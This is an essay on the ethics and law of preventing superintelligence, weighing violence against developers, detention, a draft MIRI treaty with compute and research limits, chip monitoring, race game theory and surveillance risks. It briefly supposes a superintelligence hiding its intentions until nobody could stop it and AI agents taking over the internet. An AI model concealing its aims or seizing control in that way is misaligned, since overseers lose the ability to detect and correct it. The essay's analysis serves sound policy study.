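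It is much less clear that people who contribute to advanced AI are liable to violence, partly because so many share the responsibility. Thousands write the code, and others design chips, run power stations, invest their savings or pay for subscriptions. If a small contribution is enough for liability, millions of ordinary customers are liable, but requiring a large one would exclude most of the researchers too. The same problem arises in war, where some soldiers contribute almost nothing to an unjust cause and some civilians contribute a lot. McMahan holds that people are liable to attack in war only for "specific wrongs for which they are responsible", and it is doubtful that having worked in a dangerous industry counts as one.

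Harming one researcher would also achieve very little. The grenade ends the attack, but a company that loses a researcher hires another. Yudkowsky makes the same point about executives, arguing that Google would replace the head of Google DeepMind if he tried to close it.

The uncertainty of the threat is also a problem, though not always a decisive one. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, McMahan considers a man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at someone's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. The victim is permitted to shoot first, even though the gun would probably not have fired. With six chambers, the chance of it firing is one in six, which is lower than some estimates of the risk from AI. But the revolver's odds are known, while estimates of AI risk range from almost nothing to more than 95%.

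Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as unproven. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies five premises in it. Three are that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroyed us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The book barely defends the other two. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%, and at 95% each it is 77%. Small disagreements about the premises therefore become large disagreements about the threat, and it would be hard to justify killing a person based on such an estimate.

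Liability comes in degrees, however. A developer might be liable to lose her chips or her licence without being liable to any physical harm.

### Absolute rules and thresholds

Some extreme measures would harm people who aren't liable at all, such as the neighbours of a data centre that a government bombs. Moral constraints matter most for these people. Deontologists, the philosophers who defend such constraints, often give the example of a surgeon, who must not kill a healthy patient for his organs, even to save five others.

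Absolutists believe no benefit is large enough to justify such a killing. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". People usually take this as an exaggeration, but with superintelligence it might describe the actual choice.

Absolutism allows a good deal of coercion. Absolutists typically forbid torturing people or deliberately killing the innocent, but few of them would put fines and inspections in the same class, so they can support a statutory ban or a treaty. They have more trouble with risk, since any court that jails the guilty will sometimes jail someone innocent. Yudkowsky noted in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that every legal system embodies some answer to how many innocent people it will jail to catch the guilty, even if nobody has written the number down. A rule against taking any chance of punishing the innocent would make it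 impossible to run criminal courts, and almost nobody would be protected by a rule that applied only when innocence was certain. Absolutists who want a rule between these extremes have to choose an acceptable probability, so they also need a threshold.

Threshold deontologists think that moral constraints hold until the harm to be averted is large enough, and that beyond that point an act should be judged by its consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but you may do it to save a thousand. Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, on which a worse act requires a larger benefit. Stepping on a snail needs less justification than stepping on a baby, and presumably a month's detention needs less than torture.

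The freedom to pursue one's own projects may also have a threshold, and give way when a project would lead to disaster. This counts against AI developers, because a danger great enough to justify locking up innocent people would surely already be great enough to end anyone's permission to build the AI that caused it.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander is the best-known critic of threshold deontology. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, he attacks a version of the view that Michael Moore had defended, and asks why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore summarizes Alexander's worry as the charge that deontologists add thresholds arbitrarily, only to escape counterexamples.

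Alexander also shows that a threshold can perversely give someone a reason to put another person in danger. Suppose we may kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 people, and 999 are in danger. We may not kill anyone, so all 999 die. But if someone first puts one more person in danger, the killing becomes permissible, and only one person dies.

Moore looks for an answer in the stringency of duties. If some duties are stronger than others, it is not surprising that a large enough harm can outweigh a duty, and the threshold is the point where it does. A distinction can also be real without an exact boundary. No single hair determines whether someone is bald, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, eight billion deaths are clearly above any threshold a moderate deontologist would propose.

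Alexander's objection is stronger when extinction is only possible, because people then disagree about how far above or below the threshold we are. His trick also has a counterpart in the AI debate. A campaigner who finds that the danger falls just short of justifying some measure can raise her estimate of the risk from 3% to 5% instead of putting anyone in danger, and no measurement will prove her wrong.

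### Is AI a supreme emergency?

The political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a more practical test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He regards the deliberate bombing of civilians as murder, but thinks Britain may have been justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when it was fighting almost alone. He calls such a situation a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger has to be imminent and far graver than an ordinary defeat. A Nazi victory would have meant enslavement and massacre across Europe. Walzer thinks leaders who order the killing of innocent people bear guilt for it even in a supreme emergency.

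Human extinction would be grave enough, but it is harder to argue that it is imminent, since nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be deadly. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. That danger is serious and near, but that isn't a forecast that everyone will die. Governments that worry about AI also have many other options, whereas Britain had few other ways of striking at Germany. The US Congress, for example, has not yet voted on a ban.

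Some supporters of drastic action would say that what matters is how soon we will lose the ability to prevent a disaster, not how imminent the disaster is. We normally wait until a danger is close because something less harmful may work in the meantime. But if a superintelligence hid its intentions until nobody could stop it, the last chance to act would come before the danger was visible. This reasoning is sensible for passing safety laws, but accepting it as a justification for killing would be dangerous, because governments that start preventive wars also say that it is their last chance to act.

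A supreme emergency is also supposed to be temporary. Walzer thinks Britain's emergency had passed long before its bombing of German cities reached its height, so most of the civilians were killed when the emergency no longer excused it. An emergency over AI might have no clear end. Researchers would still know how to train the models, and chips would probably keep improving, so a government that suspended the usual rules could claim decades later that the danger was as close as ever.

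### A thousand detainees

Suppose a government could cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million by detaining 1,000 innocent people for a year. In a world of eight billion people, this would save 8,000 lives in expectation, or eight for each person detained. If each person saved would otherwise have lost 40 years, the policy would save an expected 320,000 years of life in exchange for 1,000 years of detention.

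Anyone who judges only by expected results should approve of the detentions, at least if they have no other bad effects. A threshold deontologist who sets the threshold for detention at 1,000 lives should also approve, provided that 8,000 expected lives count as much as 8,000 actual ones. Many people would deny that they do, because there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the detentions make no difference to humanity's survival.

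Even the detainees might accept one argument for detention. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post about a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk, describes three people hidden in suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the railway track below. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop a train and save the two on the track. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so each person has a two-thirds chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one-third chance if somebody does. All three therefore have reason to want the push, although deontologists usually forbid it.

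Now suppose the government chooses its 1,000 detainees by a worldwide lottery. Each person has a one in eight million chance of losing a year's freedom and a one in a million chance of being saved from death. Almost everyone would accept those odds. But the argument depends on the lottery, and a real government would pick people because of what they knew or where they worked. Those people could tell beforehand that they would lose their freedom for everyone else's safety. Even a fair lottery would not amount to consent, although countries that have drafted soldiers by lottery have accepted a similar arrangement.

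Counting future people can let tiny probabilities outweigh all other considerations. If extinction would prevent a thousand trillion future lives, reducing its probability by one in a trillion is worth 1,000 lives in expectation. With more future lives, an even smaller reduction would do. This is the problem of fanaticism, the view that any sure benefit is worse than a chance of some large enough finite benefit, however small the chance. In an example from *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a fanatic with $2,000 would fund research on positronium that has a minute chance of creating astronomically many happy lives rather than save one person from malaria for certain.

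*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers you an option that is 99% as likely to succeed but would save ten times as many people. That seems a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades, your chance of saving anybody is about two in a billion. If you would rather have saved the one life for certain, you should have refused one of the trades, but it is hard to say which, because each was as attractive as the last.

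You could ignore every probability below some cut-off, but then a tiny difference in probability could determine whether billions of lives counted for anything. Or you could give each extra life less weight as the total number of good lives grows, so that no prize was ever large enough to make up for a tiny chance of winning it. But then the right choice today might depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, because their lives count toward the total. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about Egypt against later objections.

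Many people still find fanaticism harder to believe than any of its alternatives. Accepting it would make them easy to exploit, because a stranger could get their savings by promising a large enough reward. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a very small effect is good or bad. Detaining 1,000 people might cut the risk of extinction by one in a million by keeping a dangerous technique out of use, or raise it by two in a million by driving other researchers into secret projects.

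Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, which *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls permissivism. On this view, a person's preferences between a long shot and a sure thing may be incomplete, meaning that the person neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them as equal. The person could then choose either one without making a mistake.

Even if fanaticism is correct, it wouldn't justify the detentions by itself. Wilkinson argues about which prospects are better, and a deontologist can agree that saving 8,000 expected lives is better while denying that the government may lock up innocent people to do it. The problem in this example is the detentions rather than the low probability. Hardly anyone would call it fanatical to buy an asteroid telescope that offered the same one-in-a-million reduction at a reasonable price.

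### Can people trust such reasoning?

Calculations like these can make almost any act look obligatory. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people should distrust such calculations because humans run on "corrupted hardware". He suggests that evolution made people sincerely believe their tribe would be better off if they took charge, because those who took charge gained from it whether or not the tribe did. If so, a strong feeling that a terrible act serves the greater good is not much evidence that it does.

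Yudkowsky recommends following a rule such as "do not murder for the good of the tribe", even when murder would be good for the tribe. He doesn't word the exception as "even when murder *seems* good for the tribe", because people would answer that in their case it really was. He doesn't think such rules are right for their own sake, and calls them consequentialist reasoning one level up. He would not impose them on a well-designed AI that lacked the human weakness for power.

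Since the argument is about results, we should be able to check it with numbers. Suppose that only one in 100 people who conclude that they must kill somebody is right, and that the correct killing saves 50 lives while each mistaken one takes one life. If all 100 act, they save 50 people and kill 99 by mistake, so it would be better if they all followed the rule. But if the correct killing saved eight billion people, the 99 mistaken deaths would seem small by comparison. The rule then makes sense only if the mistakes can be enormous too, or if far fewer than one in 100 of these people are right. Both are plausible, since a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war, and there are few historical examples of anyone saving the world by murder. Still, the argument is weakest in the cases with the highest stakes, where people are most likely to need it.

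It can also become an excuse for doing nothing. An official who is afraid to fight a powerful industry can call his timidity humility. Yudkowsky himself imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others and would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. They would need a rule requiring them to look after themselves. People seem to have a little of both biases, and which one dominates probably depends on the person and what they stand to lose.

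AI developers deserve the same suspicion. A developer who decides that he must build the most powerful technology in history before worse people do has found an unselfish reason to acquire a great deal of power. He may be right, but neither he nor the person who wants to stop AI by terrible means should be the only judge of his own case. An outside check matters even more when many people could act alone, because the most mistaken of them may act first.

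### Conditions that most views share

People who disagree about thresholds and fanaticism can still agree on some conditions that an extreme measure must meet. Consequentialists accept these conditions because a measure that doesn't meet them will probably do more harm than good, and deontologists accept them because needless or futile harm wrongs the people who suffer it.

- Good evidence: the danger has to rest on more than the conviction of those who propose the measure, and harsher measures need stronger evidence.
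- Necessity: no less harmful measure would work about as well. If inspecting data centres would reveal dangerous training runs, a government may not read everyone's messages to look for them.
- Proportionality: the expected benefit has to be large enough for the harm, and harm to bystanders needs a much larger benefit than harm to people who knowingly break a fair law.
- A real chance of success: the measure has to be likely enough to reduce the danger, however great the danger is.
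- Accountability: those who use force have to give reasons in public, and somebody else has to be able to overrule them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the need for success with a parent whose child may have cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure it. He also thinks success is harder to achieve with AI than in most other causes. Shutting down a coal plant slightly reduces warming, but in his view shutting down 5% of AI research would save no one and only delay everyone's death a little. If he is right, most partial measures fail this condition, and only a worldwide halt could meet it. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, a partial slowdown might be enough. Greater pessimism about AI can therefore count against small coercive measures by making them look useless.

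Yudkowsky's case for using law depends heavily on accountability. People can live with the state's force because they can predict it and avoid it, for instance by paying their taxes. One commenter on his 2026 essay accepts this but argues that states don't always meet this standard and that others can meet it too. Governments often use force arbitrarily, and in the 1640s the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking. Even so, both writers can judge any measure by whether the people it harms had fair warning and a way to avoid it. An engineer who trains a forbidden model after the ban takes effect had both, but the 1,000 detainees had no warning, had broken no rule, and could have done nothing to avoid arrest.

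## How far may the law restrict chips, research and privacy to prevent superintelligence?

Engineers can obey a ban on superintelligence only if they know which training runs, chips and experiments it covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts a treaty with that level of detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues call the draft's many precise numbers best guesses.

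### What the draft treaty would forbid

The rules for training a new model depend on how many operations it takes:

- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

A separate rule forbids using more than 10²³ operations to further train models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Many of these models are public and nobody can recall them, but governments can stop people from greatly improving them.

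The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, and some models already exceed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it required the major powers to scrap dozens of warships.

The treaty's second set of rules would give governments 120 days to find every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and make sure it was in a registered building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was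 doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The restrictions would also cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in making such chips. A technical body would classify each kind of work as controlled, meaning researchers could do it under supervision, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations.

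A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Either of the two could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious and each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites.

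The technical body could grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ operations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

### Why the limits are so strict

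Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They defend the low training limit by arguing that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They want training to stop well short of dangerous capabilities because a model takes far fewer chips to run than to train, so governments would find it much harder to control a dangerous model than to prevent one.

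They would restrict research mainly because better algorithms would gradually defeat the limits on chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single discovery can also equal about two years of ordinary progress, as the transformer did. This design, which is behind today's chatbots, cut the number of operations by a factor of about seven.

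Without research limits, ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. The research ban is therefore partly meant to avoid surveillance in people's homes.

### Monitoring large clusters

Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere, along with the European Court of Human Rights, use a proportionality test to judge whether a law restricts people's rights too much. The test usually has four parts. The law must have a legitimate aim, and it must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. It must also be necessary and proportionate, in the same sense as for extreme measures generally.

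In 1958, Germany's constitutional court applied the test to a Bavarian limit on the number of pharmacies. Bavaria feared that too much competition would make pharmacists careless. The court accepted that protecting public health was a legitimate aim but struck the limit down because the state could regulate the sale of medicines directly instead.

The treaty's rule on clusters clearly has a legitimate aim, because protecting people's lives is one of the main reasons for having a government. A court would not need to be certain that superintelligence was deadly, since governments already regulate nuclear plants to prevent very unlikely accidents.

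The rule is also suitable, at least for large clusters. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and a big data centre uses too much power to hide easily. Smaller clusters are harder to find but also take longer to train anything dangerous. On the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, clusters of different sizes would reach the 10²⁴ limit in these times:

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
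|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

A milder rule that monitored only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would work less well, because someone with 1,000 unregistered chips could break the training limit in under a fortnight. But the 16-chip rule is necessary only because the training limit, 10²⁴ operations, is so low. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, as in the bill before Congress, a cluster of 160 chips would take two years to reach it, and governments could leave alone clusters much larger than 16 chips. Anyone who defends the 16-chip rule must therefore defend the 10²⁴ limit as well.

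Chips may need to be kept in registered buildings for only a few years. Researchers are working on devices inside the chips that could report each chip's location and activity. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Once these devices worked, a court could reasonably require that owners be allowed to keep their chips wherever they liked.

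The rule would mainly burden universities, start-ups and companies that own a few dozen AI chips. A laboratory with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. It could keep using its chips, but it might have to give up physical control of them and let foreign inspectors monitor their use. To train medium-sized models, developers would also have to show officials their data, which might include trade secrets or medical records. The draft would allow officials to view the data only under supervision, with a log of who had viewed what.

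Most people would lose hardly any privacy, because few households own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. Governments also already inspect some private businesses continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. If the chance of extinction is even 1%, monitoring clusters seems a small burden to accept for reducing it. Any delay to medical progress would be a much greater harm, but it would come from the halt's limit on training rather than from the monitoring.

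### Restricting research

The research ban would be harder to justify in court. It depends partly on having few people to watch. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of them might find a better method on ordinary computers without anyone noticing. Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, also warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that controls on human researchers would work far less well if AI systems could do the research themselves. Amodei says AI systems have already begun to speed up the research.

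Whether the research ban is necessary depends on how long the halt lasts. At the historical rate, six months of research would reduce the operations needed to train a given ability by less than half, and governments could compensate by lowering the limit on training. Ten years of research would reduce them to about one 59,000th, and no practical limit on clusters would be low enough. So a short pause may not need a research ban, but one lasting decades probably does. Barnett agrees that governments could manage without research restrictions for no more than a few months. Some estimates he cites put the rate of progress much higher, at up to sixtyfold a year, and at that rate even a six-month pause would be hard to sustain without a ban.

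A milder law might allow theoretical work and forbid only experiments above a certain size. It might also require researchers to get approval before publishing ways to train models across many small clusters, since these methods would help people evade inspection. These rules would preserve much of computer science but miss discoveries that need little computing power. Alternatively, the treaty could place nearly all research in its controlled category, so that researchers could continue while officials monitored them. Governments would then learn of a breakthrough, though perhaps too late to contain it.

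Researchers and their students would lose most. A doctoral student might have to abandon her subject, and a lecturer could commit an offence by teaching it. Officials would track the jobs of people who had left the field years ago and done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues mention a gentler precedent, a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying researchers to do something else wouldn't stop the most determined, but it would treat the others more fairly than threatening them.

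The ban is also vague. It covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the technical body could change the details as the science changed. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, although the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Researchers might not know whether a project was legal until they had started it. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so they might find it hard to argue that their purpose was harmless.

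American courts have never settled how far a government may go to keep such knowledge secret. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

A ban on methods for training models secretly would probably pass the proportionality test, because monitoring can't work without it, but an open-ended ban on teaching or publishing whatever officials consider an advance probably wouldn't. Governments could improve the open-ended ban by publishing a list of forbidden methods, giving notice before they add to it, and letting researchers appeal.

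### Would rival states agree?

These laws would achieve little if other countries ignored them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Many critics think an agreement is hopeless because each government does better by racing, whatever the other does.

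*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to dispute this. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but if that state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes the risk. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and both states lose an amount C in a catastrophe.

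In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%. Racing is the better choice only if 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) is greater than 0.5, where C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good victory is. This is true when C is below about 1.6. So if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, neither state gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping.

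States may still race out of fear. A state that expects its rival to race should pause only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by doing whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Inspections are most useful in this range, because they let each state see that the other has stopped.

The problem is worse when one state is behind. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the rival should race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, because that is its best chance of overtaking.

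Doubling the technological uncertainty makes agreement easier. For two equal states, the figure of 1.6 falls to about 0.8 and the figure of 8.9 to about 2.2. Both figures also fall if the loser receives some of the benefits of superintelligence, which suggests that a treaty would be more stable if its members agreed to share them.

Most people would think human extinction far more than nine times as bad as victory is good. If both governments thought so, and believed the 15% figure, they would pause without needing to trust each other. But that depends on what their leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing and cite petitions, polls and government action, including President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily.

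The model also assumes an unusually good pause, which removes all the danger and still lets one state eventually win safely. Governments have less reason to accept a pause that leaves much of the danger. The model therefore doesn't show that a treaty is likely, but it undermines the claim that self-interest makes one impossible.

### Do early measures allow milder ones?

Barnett thinks governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI if they later decide they must. Some obstacles can be reversed, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Others are almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model.

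A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so even if a government deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it could not prove this to its rivals. Governments need to monitor only training until someone has trained such a model, but afterwards they would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including many small ones.

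Barnett therefore recommends several steps that would not stop AI development. Governments would find out where chips are, require new ones to report their location, and prevent chip factories from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would also make developers disclose incidents and dangerous capabilities. He wants fewer direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. But this would strengthen some of the companies whose political influence he lists as an obstacle to restraint.

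A register of chips today might make home surveillance unnecessary later, which counts in its favour under the proportionality test. Barnett also argues, like some who call AI a supreme emergency, that the last chance to act may pass before anyone recognises it. This is a good argument for a register, which would do little harm if AI turned out to be safe. It is a weaker argument for banning research or imprisoning people, because a government could use it to justify almost any restriction at any time.

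### If anyone could build it

Suppose governments act too late, and algorithms improve until people can build dangerous AI at home. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers situations like this and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

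Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

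- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He considers four responses. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all of it would itself be a catastrophe, but slowing the most dangerous kinds and speeding up protective ones can help. The second is to change what people want, which he expects to be of limited use because a single remaining fanatic could be enough to cause disaster. The other two are extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

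To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if its price fell to about $140 per person per year, though he does not estimate what it would actually cost. The loss of liberty would be a much more serious harm than the expense. Even if the AI wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, there would be more than two million false alarms a day.

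Bostrom doesn't recommend building this surveillance system. He says it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. One of his critics concedes in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Bostrom presents a reason for surveillance rather than an overall case for it.

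Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance applies only weakly to AI at present. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, so governments can control it by inspecting buildings without watching everyone. His argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. AI research is nowhere near that unpopular. Even in the Future of Life Institute's own poll, only 64% supported its call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

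### Could the protection become a tyranny?

The economist Bryan Caplan gave the best-known warning about such powers in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat". He argues that a world government strong enough to prevent catastrophes could itself become one, because a global tyranny might last much longer than earlier ones. War destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Soviet and Chinese rulers and citizens could also see that life was better in freer, richer countries. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no better-run neighbours, and new technology could help it find dissidents and keep its leaders alive. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

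This is one person's judgement about the very distant future, but it shows that the risk of lasting tyranny should be counted. A tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a surveillance system raised the chance of such a tyranny from 5% to 10%. If tyranny and extinction were equally bad, the system would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. If tyranny were half as bad as extinction, the reduction would still have to be more than two and a half points.

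Scher and colleagues reply that tyranny is more likely without a halt. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, if anyone controlled it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is coming soon and governments won't otherwise supervise it. It is weaker against a milder plan in which outside evaluators and courts oversee the developers.

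Under the draft treaty, every country would keep its own army, police and laws, so the treaty would not create a world government. The American and Chinese vetoes would stop either government from running the system alone, but together the two could keep it going against the wishes of everybody else. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. In an economy that depended on AI, this would give the two governments enormous power over all the others.

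Expiry dates would help, but they are easy to extend. The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an end date of 2005, then renewed two of them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date at least forces legislators to vote in public to extend a power. It would suit powers over people, such as compulsory interviews, better than the training limit, because developers could stockpile chips for the day that limit ended.

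Courts can free a wrongly accused researcher or compensate a company for the chips it loses only if judges can see the evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing secrecy rules from intelligence agencies, under which an agency needs another country's permission to share that country's information, sometimes even with the agency's own overseers. A treaty that adopted those rules would need an exception for judges, because otherwise a government could punish someone on evidence that no independent person had checked.

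The best protection is probably to limit what officials can learn. An inspector who counts chips and measures their power use learns very little about anyone's politics, so a future despot would gain little by taking over the inspectorate. A system that recorded every conversation would be far more useful to him. Courts and expiry dates could do little to restrain such a system, because it would record judges and legislators too.

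## Is scientific knowledge valuable in itself or for what it brings?

The draft treaty's ban on funding, teaching or publishing some AI research would delay useful inventions. It might also do harm by keeping people from learning things that may be worth knowing even if no one can use them. How serious that harm is depends on what makes knowledge valuable.

"Scientific values" can mean the worth people place on knowledge and discovery, or the norms of inquiry, such as curiosity, openness about methods and honesty about results. A person can hold one without the other, as when a researcher who loves knowledge steals a rival's data, or a technician who finds the subject dull reports every measurement honestly.

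In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the question of whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means from the question of whether its value depends on anything else. People want happiness for its own sake, for example, but Kant thought it was good only in someone with a good will, and few people think a torturer's enjoyment of his work makes the world better.

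Knowledge might be worth having for its own sake, but only under certain conditions, perhaps that it concerns something important or that somebody understands it. Korsgaard reserves the word "intrinsic" for value that depends on nothing else, but most people who call knowledge intrinsically valuable mean only that it is worth having apart from what it leads to. An example of worthless knowledge would show that knowledge isn't intrinsically valuable in Korsgaard's sense, but it wouldn't refute this weaker claim.

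### Knowledge for its own sake

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that all human beings by nature desire to know. His evidence is that we enjoy using our senses, especially sight, even when we have no practical purpose. He adds that people took up philosophy out of wonder after they had secured the necessities of life, so they can't have done it to meet those needs. This is good evidence that people pursue knowledge for its own sake, but it doesn't show that they are right to, since some people also want revenge for its own sake.

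In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing alone, without its usual causes and effects, and asking whether its existence would still be good. Moore thought that knowledge had little or no value alone. But he thought that a whole could be worth far more than the sum of its parts, and that knowledge was an essential part of the greatest goods. For example, loving a friend who exists is much better than having the same feelings about a hallucination, and the main difference is that the belief that the friend exists is true.

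Knowledge is hard to imagine on its own, since somebody has to have it. W. D. Ross avoided this problem in *The Right and the Good* (1930) by comparing two imaginary worlds. Both contain the same amounts of virtue and pleasure, distributed in the same way, but the people in one understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the world with more understanding was better.

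Many readers agree with him, but they may be counting benefits that the example rules out. We know that people who understand disease tend to live longer, and that is hard to ignore. We can test for this by making the extra knowledge useless, for example by supposing that it concerns galaxies too distant to ever affect anyone. Some people will then care less which world exists, but probably few would say that the knowledge was worth nothing.

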